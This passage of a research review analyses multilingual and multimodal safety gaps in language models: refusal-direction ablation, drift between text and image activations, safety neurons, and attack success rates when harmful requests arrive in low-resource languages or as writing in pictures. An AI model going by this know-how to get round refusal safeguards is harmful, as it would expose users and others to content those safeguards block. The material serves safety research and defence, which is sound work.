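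Ivanova then removed the refusal direction of each language in turn and measured compliance in all of them. Raw increases are misleading, because Tajik compliance was already 92% and could rise by only 8 points. The fairer measure is the share of the possible increase that actually took place:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (100% − compliance before)

An effect of 100% means removing the direction eliminated every remaining refusal, and a negative effect means the model refused more often than before. The values below are calculated from Ivanova's compliance rates.

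| Direction taken from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% | 13% | 56% |
| Bashkir | 1% | 25% | −130% | −91% |
| Tajik | 30% | 63% | 6% | 0% |

The English refusal direction works in every language tested, so the few refusals that Qwen gives in Bashkir and Tajik depend on the same signal as its English ones. But removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, and it made Qwen refuse more often in Bashkir.

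Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects refusal anywhere. The figures support this for Bashkir, but removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, so that direction must contain some of the shared signal. The effects in the Bashkir and Tajik columns are also unstable because there were so few refusals left to remove (8% of the 572 test requests is only about 46).

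The method may explain some of the weak results. Before computing a language's refusal direction, Wang and colleagues discard the harmful requests that the model shows no tendency to refuse, so that the average reflects refusal. In a language where the model complies 92% of the time, few requests are likely to remain, and those may be unusual. The direction computed for Tajik could therefore be poor even if the model has a good one.

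The similarity between refusal directions also depends on the layer at which it is measured. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the directions, the Bashkir one was almost perpendicular to the English one, so they had almost nothing in common. But Bashkir was most similar to English at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at around layers 20 to 25. Oppong and colleagues found that Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili reproduced less than 10% of the English direction in most small models. Their full figures are for one layer, so some of the signal may have been in another. For the semantic hub hypothesis, these results mean that the shared space may be at different depths for different languages, and that the signal might be missing from a layer that a behaviour depends on.

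Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Qwen can refuse in Bashkir when this direction is added, but the silhouette score of 0.046 suggests that it mostly can't distinguish the Bashkir requests that deserve a refusal from those that don't, at least at layer 30.

### The same signal in images, audio and video

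A Bashkir request enters the model as text, just as an English one does, but an image or a recording first goes through an encoder, a separate component that turns it into activations for the language model. In *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) could change refusals through the part of the model that processes text, but the same method did not work through the image and audio encoders. If a hub for refusal exists, it is probably in the language model.

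Guo and colleagues studied why three open models refuse harmful requests in text but comply with many of the same requests given as images or audio. The models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, accept text, images, audio and video and answer in text. Of the harmful requests they understood, they complied with 82% to 86% of those given as images and 21% to 58% of those given as audio.

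They define the refusal direction differently from the language studies. It uses only harmful text requests, 520 of them, and contrasts the ones that the model refused with the ones that it accepted:

r = average activation (refused harmful text) − average activation (accepted harmful text)

If a model refuses nearly all of the 520, the second average rests on few examples and may be noisy.

They also define a drift direction, which captures how activations change when a request arrives in another medium. They took 472 harmful requests, each available as text and in several other formats, subtracted the text activation from the activation in the other format, and averaged the results. Part of this raw drift may lie along the refusal direction, so they remove that part:

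g = g(raw) − [ (g(raw) · r) / (r · r) ] r

For example, if r is (4, 0) and the raw drift is (−3, 6), then g is (0, 6). Because g is orthogonal to r, moving along g doesn't change the position along r. Each request then has one coordinate for how strongly it leans towards refusal and another for how far its medium has moved it away from text.

Guo and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each medium and found that the directions were highly similar in all three models, most of all at the final layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the similarity can't be chance. At the final layer, though, it may only reflect shared wording, because the activations there largely determine the next word, and a refusal often opens with the same few words whether the request was an image or a recording. The similarity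 in earlier layers is better evidence of a shared signal. Guo and colleagues averaged over the last 12 to 16 layers and still found it high.

Requests in the same medium drifted by similar amounts, but the amount differed between media and was largest for image-only requests. To test how drift affected refusal, Guo and colleagues took harmful requests with about the same amount of drift and calculated a silhouette score between the refused and the accepted ones, using only their positions along r. They call this score conditional refusal separability. In all three models, separability fell and the attack success rate rose as drift increased. The further a medium moves a request away from text, the less the request's position along the refusal direction indicates whether the model will refuse it.

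The trend could have other causes. Each medium has its own typical amount of drift, so comparing low with high drift is partly comparing audio with images, and images may be less safe for an unrelated reason, such as the model reading the text in them badly. The score is also less reliable where drift is highest, because the model accepts nearly everything there and the score is based on very few refusals.

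### Subtracting the drift

Guo and colleagues therefore changed the drift directly. While the model read a request, they subtracted a fixed amount of drift from its activations:

h′ = h − λg

Here h is an activation and λ sets the strength of the correction. If a request has the activation (1, 6), g is (0, 6) and λ is 0.5, the corrected activation is (1, 3). The correction leaves the position along the refusal direction at 1, so it differs from adding refusal.

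As the correction strength λ increased, the attack success rate generally fell in all three models, and refused and accepted requests became easier to separate along the refusal direction. A small correction sometimes improved performance on ordinary questions about images and audio, but a large one reduced it, presumably because the drift also carries information the models need to understand images and sounds.

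A correction at right angles to the refusal direction can lead to more refusals because each layer processes the output of the one before. Guo and colleagues applied a small correction in the earlier layers and found that the position along r rose through the middle and late layers, far more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. With less drift, the later layers seem to process the request more as they would text.

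The most persuasive evidence is that the correction moved harmful and harmless requests by different amounts. The size of the movement distinguished them with 92% to 100% accuracy, depending on the model and the media, and the researchers built their remedy, ReGap, on this signal. If the correction had simply disturbed the model and made it more cautious, both kinds of request should have moved by similar amounts. However, the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the signal may partly reflect differences in style.

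Guo and colleagues estimated the drift only from harmful requests, which is a weakness. The average difference between a harmful image and its text version includes whatever images have in common, but it could also include something specific to harmful images. Subtracting that difference might then correct for both.

### Harmless images that look like refusals

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) avoids this problem by computing a refusal direction from text alone, contrasting refused harmful requests with accepted harmless ones. It then examines where safe and unsafe images fall along that direction. Its separation score is the average similarity of unsafe images to the direction minus that of safe images, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between an image's activation and the direction. A score of zero means that safe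 and unsafe images are, on average, equally similar to the direction.

In Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5, the score was close to zero. In Gemma 3, both kinds of image lay well towards the refusal end, apparently because images in general have a component that happens to point that way. When the researchers strengthened the refusal signal at one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused to describe 96.4% of the safe images.

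They then estimated what images have in common by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no safe or unsafe content. After they subtracted this average, the separation score rose in all three models. In Gemma 3, unsafe images also moved towards refused text requests and safe images towards accepted requests. The activations already contained information about harm, but a much larger signal about the medium had hidden it. D'Incà and colleagues later built a remedy called MARS on this correction.

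An image's position along the text refusal direction means little until someone corrects for the medium. Images as a group sit further along that direction than text, so the threshold for text doesn't apply to them. In normal use, Gemma 3 refused to describe only 18% of the unsafe images, although their raw positions suggest that it should refuse nearly all of them. Asking for a description of a disturbing photo is also a milder request than asking for help with a crime, so the low refusal rate doesn't mean that the model would help with a crime.

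The displacement that D'Incà and colleagues found lies partly along the refusal direction. Guo and colleagues remove the component along this direction from their drift before using it. The studies use different models and definitions, so both findings can be right. Changing the medium may move a request both along the refusal direction and in other directions, and correcting for only one of these movements would leave the other in place.

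### How closely the language and media findings match

Both sets of studies found a refusal direction that carries over from English text, and in both, refusals became less reliable where that direction separated requests less well. The results are similar, but the studies did not measure the same thing.

| Study | What varies | How the study defines the refusal direction | What it tries to separate |
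|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues; Ivanova | Language | Harmful minus harmless requests | Harmful from harmless requests |
| D'Incà and colleagues | Text or image | Refused harmful minus accepted harmless text | Unsafe from safe images |
| Guo and colleagues | Medium of the request | Refused harmful minus accepted harmful text | Refused from accepted harmful requests |

If a model's representations of harmful and harmless requests overlap, it may be failing to detect the harm. Guo and colleagues compare only harmful requests, so their measure can't show this. A low score on their measure means that the refusal direction no longer predicts whether the model will refuse a harmful request. A model could score badly on one measure and well on the other. For instance, it might represent every harmful image far from every harmless one, yet refuse some harmful images and accept others for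 reasons unrelated to the refusal direction.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, that recognising harm and refusing are distinct inside a model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own work examines the layer where refusal takes shape, not the earlier step where the model identifies harm. Weak separation at that layer could therefore mean that the model missed the harm in a Yoruba request, or that it recognised the harm but the information did not reach the layers that produce refusals.

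There are still two reasons to think the findings are related. Wang and colleagues' experiment with accepted and refused harmful requests uses the same contrast as Guo and colleagues', and shows that accepted requests lie closer to the harmless ones. If so, the contrasts should point in similar directions, which would be easy to check by measuring the angle between them in a single model. D'Incà and colleagues also supply the comparison missing from Guo and colleagues' work, since they separate unsafe images from safe ones and find the same weakness.

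The intervention experiments on languages and media differ more than the measurements do. For media, Guo and colleagues estimated the drift away from text and found that subtracting it restored refusals. An equivalent test for languages would average the difference between English requests and their Bashkir translations, subtract it, and count the refusals, checking that the model still understands Bashkir afterwards. Experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Ivanova, which removed and added refusal directions, show that languages share a signal but not that drift causes it to weaken.

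The results also don't show that shared representations and missing safety data are competing explanations. The case for drift rests on models that refuse well in text and badly in images, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that a shortage of image examples cannot be the whole cause. But safety training may itself separate the representations of harmful and harmless requests, in which case a language or medium with few examples would have weak separability because of the shortage. The language studies and those of Guo, D'Incà and their colleagues also tested only models that answer in text, so none of them measured a refusal direction for requests whose answer is a picture. Krasnodębska and colleagues' trained models could help test whether missing data causes weak separability. Their 70B model was much safer in Slovenian after training in all twelve languages than after training in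 English alone. If separability in Slovenian is also higher in the twelve-language version, the weak signal was at least partly a result of the missing data.

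## Tests that vary language and medium together

The studies of refusal directions examined languages in some models and media in others, so the similarity between their results could be a coincidence. A better test changes the language and medium of requests to the same model, and compares the effect of each change alone with the effect of both together. Five recent studies come close to this.

The models answered in text in all five tests, so the results cover safety gaps between languages and between types of input. They can't show whether a model that refuses a harmful question in Finnish about a photo would also refuse to draw a harmful picture or speak a harmful answer.

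Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 5% of requests typed in English, 10% typed in Swahili and 15% that appear as English writing in a picture. If the language and input gaps add, Swahili writing in a picture should succeed 20% of the time (5 + 5 + 10). If they multiply, Swahili doubles the rate and the picture triples it, which gives 30%. The gaps could also cancel, because a model that can't read Swahili in a picture may give hardly any harmful replies. One number distinguishes these cases:

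extra = input gap in the other language − input gap in English

The extra is 0 if the gaps add, +10 points in this example if they multiply, and negative if they partly or wholly cancel.

### The same request, typed and as writing in a picture

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) translated harmful requests from an existing English set into Czech, German, Spanish, French, Slovenian and Valencian. They gave each request to three models as typed text and as a plain picture of the same text, with and without an added instruction meant to weaken the safeguards. The results below are for requests without the added instruction, which had an uneven effect when the request was in a picture.

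For typed requests, average attack success rates in the three lower-resource languages (Czech, Slovenian and Valencian) were 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The English rates were 1% and 2% in two models and 11% in Llama 4 Scout. With pictures, the English rates were 3% to 5%, but the lower-resource rates were 16% to 23%. Calculations from these published rates show that, in all three models, the lower-resource rates with pictures were 16 to 19 percentage points higher than adding the separate language and picture gaps would predict. Multiplying the gaps would predict no more than about 8% for any model, which is also well below the observed rates.

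Poor translation can't easily explain why pictures weakened safety more in the three languages than in English, because the typed and pictured versions had the same wording. Misreading the pictures is also an unlikely cause, since it would mostly produce irrelevant replies, whereas the models refused less and complied more. GPT-4.1 mini refused 81% of typed requests in the three languages and 57% of pictured ones, while its English refusals fell only from 87% to 81%. The study is limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet, and a single AI model judged the replies, with a small manual check.

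Models that read other languages badly show the opposite pattern. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested typed requests and writing in pictures in 12 languages. Two of the models, PALO and PARROT, learned to handle pictures in other languages only late in training, from multilingual instruction examples. PALO gave unsafe replies to 6% of typed Bengali requests and 4% of typed Urdu ones, far below its rates in English, Spanish and French. When the harmful words appeared in a picture, PALO gave unsafe replies up to 35% of the time in English but 0% to 4% of the time in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu.

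PALO and PARROT rarely refused in these cases either. They described things that weren't in the picture, repeated themselves or answered something else, so their low unsafe rates are safety by failure. A third model, Qwen3-VL, had multilingual data throughout its training and showed the reverse pattern. Typed English was the safest, with 3% unsafe replies, and Bengali the least safe, with 16%. When the writing was in pictures, the unsafe rate stayed between 5% and 16% for every combination of languages, so pictures did not raise the worst rate.

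Malik and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL really refuses across languages. It refuses more than PALO, but its refusal rates for pictures were only 4% to 21%, and at least 63% of its replies were neither refusals nor unsafe. Many of these may have been sensible answers, but some could have been misreadings, so safety by failure may still account for part of the result.

### Harm in the picture or in the question

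*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 100,440 pairs of a picture and a typed question in ten languages. In 49,440 "image-risk" pairs, the picture shows something harmful or contains harmful text, and the question sounds innocent by itself. In the other 51,000, the "text-risk" pairs, the question is harmful and the picture is a harmless scene related to it, such as an ordinary office for a question about fraud.

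The difference between the two halves is not an input gap, because they contain different requests and every request includes both a picture and typed text. Comparing languages within each half is fairer, because the requests in each pair are translations of one another. For image risks, the researchers also translated any writing inside the pictures.

Shi and colleagues tested 11 open models in ten languages and compared English and Chinese, which they call high-resource, with the other eight. For image risks, the attack success rate was higher in English and Chinese (34.4%) than in the other languages (31.7%). For text risks, it was lower (44.1% against 47.9%). They suggest that the models recognise harmful requests less reliably in the other eight languages, which raises the rate for text risks, but also understand pictures less well in them, which lowers the rate for image risks. In one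 of their examples, a model gave a harmful answer in English but misread the Arabic version of the picture and gave an off-topic reply.

The trends are small and have exceptions. Gemma 3 was less safe in English and Chinese for both kinds of risk. Ratings from GPT-5, the main judge, differed from human ratings on about 7% of replies, which is more than the difference between the language groups. A second judge's ratings showed the same trends, however. The explanation rests on examples, because the researchers did not measure comprehension separately. The test also doesn't cover languages like Zulu or Igbo. Its eight "non-high-resource" languages include German, French, Spanish and Japanese, which Joshi and colleagues put in the same top class as English.

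Three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models provide better evidence for the explanation. The table shows the rate in the eight other languages minus the rate in English and Chinese, in percentage points, averaged over the small and medium-sized models of each generation.

| Generation | Gap for image risks | Gap for text risks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | −7.7 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.4 | +7.0 |
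| Qwen3-VL | +3.5 | +11.9 |

The models became safer overall, with the average attack success rate falling from 54% to 31%, but safety improved more in English and Chinese. Within each generation, larger models were also safer than smaller ones, by a greater proportion in English and Chinese. As a result, the gap for text risks widened and the gap for image risks reversed. We would expect this if the older models looked safe in the eight languages partly because they couldn't follow the pictures.

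Results from three stronger models complicate this account. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemini 3 were again slightly less safe in English and Chinese for image risks, with an average of 25% against 22% in the other languages. The published rates appear to come from only about 300 requests in English and Chinese for each kind of risk, so the three-point difference could be chance. The gap between the two language groups was much larger for text risks, at 12 points.

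### Whether the gaps add, multiply or cancel

The best evidence on this in *Lingua-SafetyBench* is a smaller experiment with InternVL3.5, Llama 3.2 Vision and MiniCPM-V 4.5. Shi and colleagues gave each model the harmful typed questions alone, with a picture of random noise, and with the related harmless picture. The table shows average attack success rates.

| What the model received | English and Chinese | Other eight languages | Language gap (points) |
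|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 19.1% | 28.2% | +9.0 |
| Question and noise picture | 34.4% | 36.3% | +1.9 |
| Question and related picture | 43.8% | 47.9% | +4.1 |

Adding a related picture raised the rate by about 25 points in English and Chinese and by 20 points in the other languages. The combined gap was therefore about 5 points smaller than the sum of the language gap and the picture gap. This is an average across three models. The combined gap almost equalled the sum in InternVL3.5 but was well below it in the other two.

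The noise picture has no meaning, yet it made the models much less safe in English and Chinese. This fits the finding by Guo, D'Incà and their colleagues that a picture shifts a model's activations regardless of what it shows. But the questions often refer to a picture, so a model that received none may have been confused, which would make the models in the first row look safer than they are.

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) published per-language results for three unmodified models in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*. These results vary just as much, and they come from a harder selection from the same benchmark, with about 250 requests per language for each kind of risk. The gaps below are the average rate in the other nine languages minus the English rate.

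| Model | English, image risks | Gap, image risks | English, text risks | Gap, text risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.3% | +18.2 | 14.1% | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 21.8% | +2.0 | 5.1% | +12.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 17.1% | +4.2 | 18.4% | +4.4 |

The safety gap between languages is three times as large for image risks as for text risks in Qwen3-VL, six times as large for text risks as for image risks in Llama, and about the same for both in LLaVA.

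No single rule fits all these results, but it seems to matter whether the model can read the request and how often it already fails on typed English. The gaps cancel in PALO because it understands almost nothing of Bengali writing in a picture. GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful replies to only 1% or 2% of typed requests in each of the seven languages, so a weakness in Slovenian hardly showed in that rate until a picture also weakened its refusals. MiniCPM-V 4.5 already gave harmful replies to 40% of the typed questions in the eight other languages, so its language gap was visible without pictures, and there was less room for a picture to add to it.

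A common refusal threshold could produce both patterns, but it can't be the whole explanation. If changing the language and changing the medium each move requests towards the threshold, the two changes together let through far more requests than either alone when the starting rate is near zero. However, if a picture moved requests equally far in every language, the threshold example from the previous section would predict a rate of about 6% for GPT-4.1 mini in the three lower-resource languages, and the actual rate was 23%. Pictures must therefore have weakened this model's refusals more in Slovenian than in English, so its language and medium gaps are not independent.

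### Safety neurons

The neuron study by Shi and colleagues suggests why pictures might do more damage in some languages. Each layer of a language model has a part that expands its activations into a longer list of numbers and then compresses them again. Each number in the longer list is a neuron. The researchers score every neuron by how active it is and how strongly it affects the compressed result:

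importance = size of average activation × length of output weights

A neuron's output weights determine what it adds to the layer's output. For each language and each kind of risk, the researchers take the 3% of neurons in each layer that are most important for harmful requests, then remove any that are also in the top 3% for harmless questions about pictures. They call the rest safety neurons. For example, if the top neurons are 4, 9, 17 and 30 for harmful requests and 4, 9, 21 and 30 for harmless ones, only neuron 17 remains.

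The harmful and harmless questions come from different datasets, so some of these neurons might respond to style or topic. To check, Shi and colleagues switched the neurons off in Qwen3-VL. The average attack success rate rose from 31% to 51% for image risks and from 20% to 58% for text risks, while switching off the same number of random neurons made little difference. Scores on mathematics and general image questions hardly changed, so the neurons seem to matter mainly for safety.

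Among the ten languages, those with more safety neurons had lower attack success rates (a correlation of −0.81 for image risks and −0.70 for text risks). Because the 3% cut-off is the same for every language, a language has few safety neurons when harmful and harmless requests use mostly the same neurons. The count is therefore similar to separability, and the correlation agrees with the evidence from refusal directions.

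Within a single language, 70% to 80% of the safety neurons for text risks and image risks were the same. Different languages shared fewer safety neurons, about 55% to 60% among French, Spanish and German, and 30% to 40% between Chinese and the European languages. The overlap between languages was also smaller for image risks than for text risks. Shi and colleagues think this is because the model links pictures to words differently in each language, so it depends more on language-specific neurons. If so, a picture could well weaken safety more in some languages than in others, as it did in Slovenian.

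Some of the neurons shared between text and image risks may respond to the format of the requests, because both kinds of request contain a picture and a question typed in the same language. Comparing typed requests alone with pictures alone might show a smaller overlap.

The researchers also tested whether safety neurons found for one kind of risk also work against the other, without a new search. Using the text-risk neurons against image risks lowered the attack success rate by 45%, and using the image-risk neurons against text risks lowered it by 60%. Neurons found in German and in Chinese both helped in French and Spanish, but the German ones worked better.

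The choice of neurons may not account for much of these reductions. In a separate test, training Qwen3-VL's own safety neurons reduced the rates to 6.2% for image risks and 5.5% for text risks, but training random neurons reduced them to 7.7% and 7.3%. Much of a 45% reduction could therefore come from the safety examples used in training. The test that switched neurons off is better evidence that a small set of neurons matters, because it involved no training.

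### Training shared neurons on English examples

The same group used English examples alone in a later study. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, start by finding safety neurons for image risks and text risks in six languages, in much the same way as before. They then combine the sets in two steps:

shared across media (for one language) = image-risk neurons ∩ text-risk neurons

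anchor = neurons shared across media in English and in at least one other language

The symbol ∩ means the neurons in both sets. If neurons 17, 22 and 40 are shared across media in English, 17 and 51 in German, and 22 and 63 in Japanese, the anchor contains 17 and 22. A neuron doesn't have to appear in every language, so the anchor may include some that only English and one closely related language share.

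Switching off the anchor neurons in Qwen3-VL, which are shared across both languages and media, raised the attack success rate to about 50% for both image and text risks. Switching off the neurons that were shared across media but not with English raised it much less, to 35% for image risks and 26% for text risks. The anchor neurons therefore seem to contribute most to the model's resistance to attacks, which is direct evidence that the two safety gaps share part of their mechanism.

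Shi and colleagues then trained only the anchor neurons, about 0.03% of the model's weights, on English safety examples. The table compares this method with other ways of training on the same English data. Each cell gives the attack success rate, first for image risks, then for text risks, averaged over ten languages.

| What the training changed | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
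|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.1% / 29.3% | 23.6% / 16.2% | 30.7% / 19.6% |
| All weights | 8.1% / 6.9% | 13.5% / 7.1% | 17.7% / 9.3% |
| Random neurons | 17.7% / 14.5% | 12.4% / 9.0% | 19.3% / 12.4% |
| Anchor neurons | 4.9% / 5.6% | 5.7% / 2.9% | 10.0% / 6.9% |

Training the anchor neurons worked best in all three models, but ordinary training on English examples also helped a lot. This matches the results for text, where training on English refusals made a large model much safer in Polish. Training the anchor neurons also helped in the four languages not used to find them: Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian. In Qwen3-VL, the average rate in those languages fell from 35% to 13% for image risks and from 21% to 9% for text risks.

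These improvements came with a modest rise in Gemma's refusals of harmless questions about pictures, from 4 of 218 before training to 20 after. Qwen3-VL's refusals fell from 15 to 14. The questions come from an ordinary test of ability, so few are likely to sound dangerous. A test of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones might have produced more refusals.

The results are less informative for low-resource languages. On MultiJail, the trained Qwen3-VL gave no harmful replies in Bengali, but the original model's rate was already 0.3%, about one prompt in 315, which left almost nothing for training to improve. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, found Bengali to be the least safe language for Qwen3-VL. The two tests used different prompts and judges, so the near-zero rate on MultiJail might reflect the judge or failed replies.

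Comparing the group's two neuron studies also shows that English examples fall short mainly on image risks. Both studies use the same test and include LoRA, a common method that trains small added components instead of the full model. LoRA reduced Qwen3-VL's rate for image risks to 14.8% with English examples alone and to 7.2% with examples in all ten languages. For text risks the rates were much closer, at 8.1% and 6.9%. Llama's rate for image risks was 11.6% after English-only training and 5.6% after training in ten languages, but for text risks English-only training did better (6.1% against 8.6%).

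Safety training for image risks therefore seems to need examples in other languages more than training for text risks does, which is consistent with the weaker overlap of safety neurons. But the ten-language training used 9,830 examples, ten times as many as the English-only training, and the training settings also differed, so image risks may just require more examples, in any language.

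## How producing an image differs from answering in another language

The findings about refusal directions and safety neurons come from written answers, so they apply to images only if producing an image is, for the model, much like writing in another language. A model answers in Yoruba the same way it answers in English, by predicting one token after another from a single vocabulary, and it can use those tokens to refuse. Once it has started producing an image, it may have no way to refuse.

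### Where a refusal can occur

A model can refuse at any point while writing a reply. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) notes that models usually decide whether to refuse in the first sentences, so its 768-token limit on replies hardly affected refusals. A model can also stop partway through a harmful answer, which usually leaves the reader with only part of it. This is true in both Yoruba and English, even if the model refuses less often in Yoruba.

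A unified model has to switch from writing to drawing to produce a picture. Janus-Pro, which generates image tokens, marks the switch with a special start-of-image token. The model can predict this token itself, perhaps after a sentence agreeing to the request, or the software can insert it before the model has produced anything, as in Janus-Pro's standard image mode. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with both arrangements.

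Whether the model or the software starts the image can make a large difference. Suppose that when someone asks for a harmful picture, a model gives a refusal a probability of 90% and the start-of-image token a probability of 10%. If the token is sampled from these probabilities, the model draws the picture one time in ten. If the software inserts the start-of-image token, the model draws the picture every time, with the same weights. It also can't stop early, because it has to fill a fixed grid of image tokens.

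In some systems, the language model guides an attached diffusion component that doesn't output text. Such a system can refuse only if its designers let the language model decide whether to start that component. Harmon, a small unified model that builds up an image's internal representation over several passes, has the same limitation. It always produces an image, so Aerni and colleagues could not train it to refuse as they trained Janus-Pro.

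A chatbot can also write a description and send it to a separate image generator. This design is the most like answering in another language, because the language model decides in text whether to send the description or decline. However, the generator receives only the description, which may leave out the part of the conversation that made the request harmful.

| Design | What starts the output | When the model can refuse in words |
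|---|---|---|
| Written answer in any language | Nothing special | At any token |
| Image tokens | A start-of-image token, from the model or the software | Before the token, if the model chooses it |
| Attached diffusion part | The software's mode or a signal from the language model | Before the diffusion part starts, if the language model controls it |
| Separate generator | A written description from the language model | Instead of sending the description |

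OpenAI has not published GPT-5's design. Aerni and colleagues think the model represents images and text in a shared space, because it can edit a picture accurately over several messages.

With any of these designs, the service can check a finished picture before the user sees it. This is harder with text, which chatbots usually display as they write it. Lee and colleagues found that every refusal of an image request by GPT-5 and Gemini came from the surrounding service rather than the model itself, which is consistent with such checks.

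Developers can also train a model to choose between refusing and drawing. Aerni and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro on 110 requests for pictures of one forbidden subject, each followed by a written refusal, and 110 harmless requests, each followed by an agreement and the start-of-image token. Afterwards the model refused most requests for the subject and drew a picture for every harmless request. The experiment covered only one subject and the test repeated a few short phrases, so it provides little evidence about refusing harmful images in general. But it does show that a lack of refusals in image mode comes from how developers build and train the system, which they can change.

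### What a model can draw but not describe

Aerni and colleagues mostly studied knowledge rather than refusal. They found that unified models could draw things from memory that they could not describe in writing, and named this modal aphasia, after the human condition that impairs language.

Researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw nine well-known film posters, including those for *The Matrix* and *Back to the Future*. In separate conversations, without web search, they asked it to describe the same posters. Claude Opus 4.1 compared the results with the originals and compiled a checklist for each poster, which the researchers corrected by hand. The checklist for the second Harry Potter film, for instance, specified that Harry should be holding a sword and Dumbledore should not appear. The drawings failed about 6% of the items on the checklists, and the descriptions failed about 45%.

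Part of the difference comes from how the checklists were written. The items checking that something was absent were based on inventions the grader had already noticed, which occurred only in the descriptions. In the one grading run with published counts, the descriptions failed 20 of these 21 items. On the other 122 items, the descriptions failed 43 (35%) and the drawings failed 6 (5%), so the gap remains large without the absence items.

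The test favoured drawing in other ways. Aerni and colleagues chose posters that GPT-5 had probably seen often, and picked the more accurate drawing when ChatGPT offered several. They left out Gemini and Grok, which could not reproduce the posters. The result shows that a model can draw much better than it describes, but not how often this happens. Telling ChatGPT to visualise each poster before describing it did not remove the problem.

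Aerni and colleagues suspect the cause is an imbalance in the training data, since a web page is more likely to show a film's title with its poster than with a detailed description of the poster. Similarly, one explanation for the language gap is a shortage of examples.

Because GPT-5's training is secret, the researchers repeated the test on Janus-Pro and Harmon using fictional people, whom neither model could have seen before. They trained both models to draw 600 portraits of these people from their names, changing only the language model's weights so that everything the system learned had to be stored there. Given a name, the models drew eye colour, hair and accessories with high accuracy. On multiple-choice questions about the same people, they scored barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

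For another test, Aerni and colleagues invented words for seven shapes, six colours, five background patterns and four positions. They trained the models on 80% of the 840 possible combinations. The models also drew the remaining combinations accurately, so they had learned what each invented word looked like and had not just memorised whole pictures. But they could not match the invented words to ordinary English words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but when it had to name the position a word stood for, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Its best written result was for shapes, at 23% against 14% for guessing.

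Harmon's results are less reliable because the model handles text poorly in general and sometimes gave no usable answer. But it did clearly better on easy control questions about the faces than on questions about what it had learned to draw, so its weakness with text does not explain the whole gap.

These results fit poorly with the semantic hub hypothesis. If Janus-Pro represented its invented word for a triangle close to the word "triangle", it should have been able to match the two. A short round of training on pictures may not be enough to bring the two representations close together.

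In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested three other unified models with 350 invented facts, such as the number on a fictional player's shirt. The training captions named the player, and only the picture showed the number. To try to connect text and images, the researchers gave the models written questions and answers about half of the players, objects and places, and tested them on the other half. In a further version, they added examples in which the model draws a picture, examines it and then answers. The table shows the percentage of correct results.

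| Model | Drawn correctly | Answered in text, pictures only | After written lessons | After lessons that include drawing | Same model, drawing before it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31% | 9% | 15% | 17% | 21% |
| GLM-Omni | 54% | 15% | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61% | 20% | 28% | 29% | 35% |

Guessing would get about 16% of the text answers right, so without lessons only SenseNova-U1 did better than chance, and only slightly. After lessons, SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the shirt numbers correctly, but neither kind of lesson enabled any model to state a new player's number in writing. When the models could draw first, they got 4% to 36% of the numbers right in writing, so some of the knowledge became available in text only through a picture.

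Both studies test whether knowledge learned from pictures reaches text. Their memory tests don't measure the reverse, which safety training mostly depends on, because the model learns from text which things are harmful and has to apply this when it generates images.

### Refusing a word or refusing a picture

Aerni and colleagues also tested a safety scenario in which a developer wants to stop Janus-Pro from drawing feet, a harmless stand-in for prohibited content, but doesn't know that the training data also contain a rare expression for them. To simulate this, they first trained the model to draw feet in response to an obscure phrase with fewer than ten search results. They then trained it to refuse requests containing the ordinary word, similar terms or deliberate misspellings.

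The models refused 89% of the image requests with the ordinary word, but only 24% of those with the rare expression. The 24% is an average over three training runs. Two of the models never refused the rare expression, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. Three runs are too few to establish a typical rate, but the rare expression led to fewer refusals in all of them. The models could still draw feet when the software inserted the start-of-image token, so the safety training had changed whether they started an image without removing that ability.

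Aerni and colleagues conclude that the concept exists separately in the image medium, where training on text did not affect it. A simpler reading is that the model did not know the rare expression meant feet, because it had seen the expression only as a label for pictures and no text had taught it the meaning. The model would then have failed to recognise the request, as models often do in low-resource languages. Both conditions asked for a picture, so the difference between 89% and 24% is between two wordings of the same request, not between two types of output. The refusal examples were also replies to image requests, so the experiment can't show whether refusals of text requests carry over to images.

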